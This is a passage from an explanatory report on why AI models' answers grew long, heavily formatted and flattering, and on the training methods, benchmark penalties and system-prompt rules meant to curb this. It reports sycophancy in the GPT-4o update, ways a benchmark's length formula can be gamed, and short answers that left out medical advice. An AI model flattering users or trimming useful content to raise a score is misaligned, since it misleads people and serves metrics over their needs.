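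Rising standards could still have contributed to the drift without the leaderboard. A developer who gets more complaints about an unchanged model may think it has become worse and make it more thorough. Users called GPT-4 lazy in late 2023, though OpenAI said it had not updated the model for almost a month. Standards could have risen in the same way among hired annotators and a product's own users. Rising standards would then be another cause of both the votes and the models' style, so a link between the two would not show that the leaderboard influenced style. The data also end in August 2024, before the flattering GPT-4o and the heavily formatted Gemini 2.5 Pro.

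### Evidence that would settle it

Developers could answer much of this question from their own records. A company often chooses each release from several versions of a model. If it kept each version's Arena score, internal test results and answers to a fixed set of prompts, a researcher could test whether the Arena score influenced the choice after accounting for the internal results. The researcher could then compare the answers to measure how much longer, warmer or more formatted the chosen versions were than the rejected ones. Records from before the leaderboard opened would show how the company chose without Arena scores.

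An experiment like *RSI Arena* with control groups could measure the effect of votes more cleanly. Researchers could give the same training agents many copies of one model, divided at random into three groups. The first group would receive arena conversations with votes, the second the same conversations without votes, and the third only private comparisons. All three would have the same time and computing power. If models trained with arena votes gave longer answers than those trained with private comparisons, the difference would come from something specific to the arena, not from tastes that its voters share with annotators. A fourth group could see only a public rank, which would separate the effect of the incentive to rank highly from the value of the data.

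LMArena could run a similar trial with real companies. For each model a developer tests privately, LMArena could randomly choose whether to report a raw score or a style-adjusted one, then record which model the developer releases. Companies might refuse, because the choice of a flagship model matters a great deal to them. They might also use the votes they receive to calculate the score LMArena withheld.

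An easier comparison would use Arena's search and text leaderboards. In August 2025, Arena returned the search leaderboard to a ranking without style adjustment because style seemed to affect votes differently there, but it kept the adjustment on the text leaderboard. While this difference lasted, extra length could still raise the rank of a model's search version but not its chat version. A study could track both versions from the same developers over time on fixed prompts, which would remove many differences between companies. However, search answers also contain citations and retrieved text, so their length might have changed for other reasons.

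Even good results from these studies would show only how the leaderboard affected individual developers. Its effect on the whole industry is harder to measure, because companies copied each other and no current assistant was developed in a world without the leaderboard. A small effect on one prominent model might have spread to many others, and comparing those models with each other would not reveal it.

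## What have developers done to shorten and calm answers?

Researchers have changed training rewards and loss functions, and benchmark designers have begun to deduct points for length. Companies have written rules about lists and flattery and given users settings for length and tone. In experiments, the training methods stop answers from growing out of control but rarely make them shorter than before tuning. Wordiness and flattery fell most with two new models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers haven't explained how. Many ChatGPT users missed the old warmth, and OpenAI has restored part of it.

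### A reward model with a separate score for length

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. It is hard to choose the size of the penalty, because the link between length and reward shifts as the model's answers change. *ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, splits the reward in two while the reward model learns from human comparisons:

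$$r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y)$$

The sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the loss pulls the two parts in different directions:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here *L* is the answer's length in tokens and ρ is a correlation. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when *r_L* correlates perfectly with length and *r_Q* doesn't correlate with length. The researchers then discard *r_L* and train the assistant on *r_Q* alone.

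Researchers trained two reward models on about 22,000 comparisons from Open Assistant, an ordinary one and one that scored length separately from quality. With the split model, the rank correlation between the quality score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The near-zero correlation makes the cure look more complete than it was. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. When they preferred the shorter one, the ordinary model agreed 39.3% of the time and the split model 45.4%, which is still worse than a coin toss. When they preferred the longer one, the split model agreed 82.4% of the time. It therefore chose the longer answer in about

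$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times (1 - 0.454) \approx 73\%$$

of pairs. That is less than the ordinary model's 78% but more than people's 66%. The likely reason is that the correlation covers answers to many different prompts, while each choice is between two answers to the same prompt.

Training on *r_Q* produced better assistants at a given length, and it helped more than a plain penalty per token. Eight students compared assistants whose answers had similar average lengths, and they preferred the ones trained with the split reward at all three lengths, which ranged from about 220 to 265 tokens. This shows that quality improved, not that answers got shorter.

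### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the correction into the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

Here Δ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and |*y*| is an answer's length in tokens. Ordinary DPO uses only Δ. Suppose α is 0.01, one of the values they used, and training has just begun, so Δ is zero. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length terms add 1, and the pair's weight in the next training step is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns almost three times as much from a pair in which people chose the shorter answer.

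After two passes through the data on Anthropic's conversations, the corrected model's answers were little more than half as long as those from ordinary DPO. They also won more often with GPT-4 as the judge, although GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. In the broader comparison, win rates rose slightly on the conversations and fell slightly on Reddit summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The correction offset the preference for length without removing it, since the implicit reward still rose with length on the tuned models' own answers.

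Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide by length instead. Their implicit reward is the average log probability per token:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Averaging a score over a response's tokens, instead of summing it, keeps the score from depending heavily on length. Without the averaging, a Mistral 7B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model began to write long, repetitive text.

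Dividing by length prevented that failure but didn't produce short answers. These are average lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters, for two models that had already been through their developers' own tuning:

| Model | Average length | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,899 | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with DPO | 1,837 | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 1,825 | 44.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,571 | 51.1% |
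| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 1,833 | 72.4% |

Tuning with SimPO made Llama's answers 4% shorter, about the same length as with ordinary DPO, but made Gemma's 17% longer. The tuned Gemma rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, perhaps partly because voters there like longer answers.

Meng and colleagues also tried Park's correction on four models. Compared with ordinary DPO, it changed the length-corrected win rate by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 points, so it did little for quality after controlling for length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* describes another version of DPO that shortened answers and also improved performance, especially in reasoning.

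None of these methods corrects for layout. The developers of Tülu 3 used a variant of DPO that corrects for length, but the answer Lambert printed still gained thirteen list items. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training objectives, so outsiders don't know whether they use any of these methods.

### Deducting points for length

A developer who corrects for length in training may lose points on benchmarks that reward longer answers. This happens easily with checklist grading, because a longer answer has more chances to include each item. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 505 to 1,905 characters and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 824 to 2,519. On average, the score rose by 0.058 for every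 additional 1,000 characters.

OpenAI built a deduction into HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical tasks that it scores against doctors' checklists. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here *s* is the checklist score and ℓ the length of the visible answer in characters. With *c* set to 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 cost 2.94 points out of 100. On a related test, HealthBench Hard, they cost 7.84 points. The report gives these adjusted scores for models running without reasoning, and approximate average lengths for two of them:

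| Model | Hard: score | Hard: length | Professional: score | Professional: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 25.25 | 4,100 | 43.10 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.21 | 1,700 | 59.08 | 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.97 | not given | 57.76 | not given |

KMed-31B lost about 16 points on Hard and 7 on Professional because of the length of its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 3 points on Professional and gained about 2 on Hard, where its answers were shorter than 2,000 characters.

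That gain points to a weakness in the formula. The length adjustment continues below 2,000 characters, so an empty answer with a checklist score of zero would get 15.7 points on Hard. In practice, a developer can gain points by dropping a useful detail whenever its length lowers the score more than its content raises it.

Some developers already design their systems to avoid the deduction for length. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a system of cooperating AI agents that they tested on HealthBench Professional. They set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters per answer and a hard limit of 4,000. The system's score rose when they cut its answers from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The cut alone would reduce the deduction by 4.7 points, so the medical content may not have improved.

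OpenAI also reports answer length for its own models. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page reproduces a result from OpenAI's documentation for a preview of GPT-5.6, whose answers averaged 1,764 characters. Adjusting for length raised the model's score from 55.6 to 57.0.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its apps in August 2024, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). The first ones are dated 12 July 2024. In them, Anthropic told Claude 3 Haiku to give "concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough answers to complex ones, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. It told Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to open with filler such as "Certainly!".

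In May 2025, Anthropic added a rule against praise to its prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, telling the model never to start by calling a question, idea or observation good, great or fascinating, or by using any other positive adjective. The blog post *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) argues that the rule was a quick fix inspired by the flattering GPT-4o update in April, which came too late for Anthropic to retrain its own model. The timing fits, but this is an outsider's inference, and the earlier rule against filler shows that Anthropic already cared how Claude's answers began.

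Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before someone told it not to. For praise, the scores from Findeis and colleagues support this reading only weakly, since Claude was never more complimentary than GPT-4o. Anthropic may have been guarding against a problem it had seen in a rival's product.

PromptHub's *an analysis of the claude 4 system prompt* notes that Anthropic discouraged lists and tables in casual chat and asked for prose in technical documentation. In the version of the prompt that *delta prompts* quotes, Claude must always comply when a user asks for minimal formatting, and each bullet point should be at least one or two sentences long. The bullet-point rule discourages lists of fragments, but it can also make an answer longer, since a list of five names would become at least five sentences.

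*evolution of claude system prompts*, a comparison of the published versions, found that the rules against over-formatting had stopped changing by early 2026 and listed them among Anthropic's "solved problems". That was premature, since Anthropic changed the passage on lists again for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 4.7 also used much more bold type in its answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Freeburg's experiment showed that an instruction can remove nearly all markdown, so people using the apps, where these rules apply, may have seen far less of this increase than programmers did. Nobody appears to have published counts from the apps.

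Anthropic says its formatting rules are meant to make answers clear. In April 2026, according to a comparison titled *Claude Opus 4.7*, it also added advice to say less and give shorter replies as a precaution when a conversation feels risky.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI said it wanted the assistant to be thorough and to take on laborious tasks, but warned that redundant text wastes users' time and the money of developers, who pay by the token. Its default was "thorough but efficient", which leaves the balance between the two to training.

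OpenAI added a rule against sycophancy in February 2025 because the assistant is meant to help users, not flatter them. Two months later it released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI later admitted that it had no test for sycophancy. A written rule evidently has little effect when training rewards the opposite behaviour and nobody tests for it.

OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care. It reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Outsiders now have fewer specific rules to check an answer against. It's too early to tell whether this change to the Model Spec has affected the models'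 style.

### Settings for length and personality

In August 2025, OpenAI gave programmers a verbosity setting with GPT-5, which can be low, medium (the default) or high. An explicit request overrides the setting, so a user who asks for five paragraphs should still get five. Borisov and colleagues left such settings at the provider's default for their main YapBench results. They list separate scores for reasoning but none for verbosity, so their leaderboard doesn't show how much the low setting would shorten answers.

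At the same time, ChatGPT users became able to choose a personality, at first from Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI widened the choice in November 2025, with options such as Friendly, Professional and Efficient. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. OpenAI had explained the idea in spring 2025, when it argued in its first account of the flattering update that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

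Settings help the people who find them, and everyone else still gets the default. Training a model to have a personality can also go wrong. Findeis and colleagues mention a fault OpenAI described in April 2026, in which flawed personality training made its models bring up goblins far too often.

### Announcements and measurements

Developers' announcements match the measured changes only some of the time. This table uses excess length from YapBench and the winning margins over GPT-4o's November 2024 version from Findeis and colleagues:

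| Date | Announcement or rule | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI asks for "thorough but efficient" answers | Excess length: 252.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, 167.2 for GPT-4o |
| May 2025 | Anthropic forbids opening praise in Claude's apps | Compliments: −0.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, −0.02 for Sonnet 4 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI calls GPT-5 less effusive, with fewer unnecessary emojis | GPT-5-Chat: 0.20 for compliments, 0.08 for emojis |
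| November 2025 | OpenAI calls GPT-5.1 warmer and more conversational | GPT-5.1-Chat: −0.18 for friendliness, −0.85 for verbosity |
| November 2025 | Google calls Gemini 3's answers concise and direct, without flattery | Compliments: 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro |

Google's description fits best, although Gemini 3 Pro still wrote more than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's description of GPT-5 seems to contradict the measurements because the two use different baselines. OpenAI was presumably comparing GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of summer 2025, whose personality it had updated several times since November 2024. GPT-5.1 is stranger because the judge found it less friendly than GPT-4o while OpenAI was calling it warmer. A very short answer has less room for friendly remarks. The second judge also found GPT-5.1's language much more casual than GPT-4o's, which may be closer to what OpenAI meant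 by "warmer".

Even when a measurement matches a company's announcement, the dates don't show which change had the effect. A new model comes with new data, new rewards and often a new prompt, and no company has published a comparison of the same model with and without one of these remedies. The researchers probably queried the models outside the apps, in which case Anthropic's rule against praise could not have affected these scores.

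Some models stayed wordy. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, released in December 2025, had an excess length of 896 characters in the tests by Borisov and colleagues, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2, released the same month. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more than Gemini 3 Pro, which undid part of Google's reduction. In November 2026, KMed-31B's medical answers were still about 40% longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's on one HealthBench test and well over twice as long on the other. Comparable figures don't yet seem to exist for the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

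Shortening an answer can also make it worse. Some of the brief spoken answers to the user with a head injury left out the advice to get medical care. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that call for detail, such as teaching, so that their benchmark doesn't reward "pathological brevity".

### When a calmer model replaced a warm one

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. Many users complained that the new model was curt and cold, and some wrote that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

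On 15 August the company said it had made GPT-5 friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The update may partly explain GPT-5-Chat's high score for compliments, since an LLM judge asked which answer compliments the user more would probably count "Good question" as a compliment.

GPT-5-Chat was wordier and more enthusiastic than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the users who complained were comparing it with a later and probably warmer version. ChatGPT also passed some questions to a separate reasoning version of GPT-5, which gave very short answers in the physics test. People who had talked to one model every day for months might also have disliked any replacement.

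OpenAI kept adjusting the tone after that, and by GPT-5.3-Chat some of the friendliness had returned without GPT-5-Chat's extra compliments.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That percentage understates the demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, so even 0.1% of a day's users could be several hundred thousand people.
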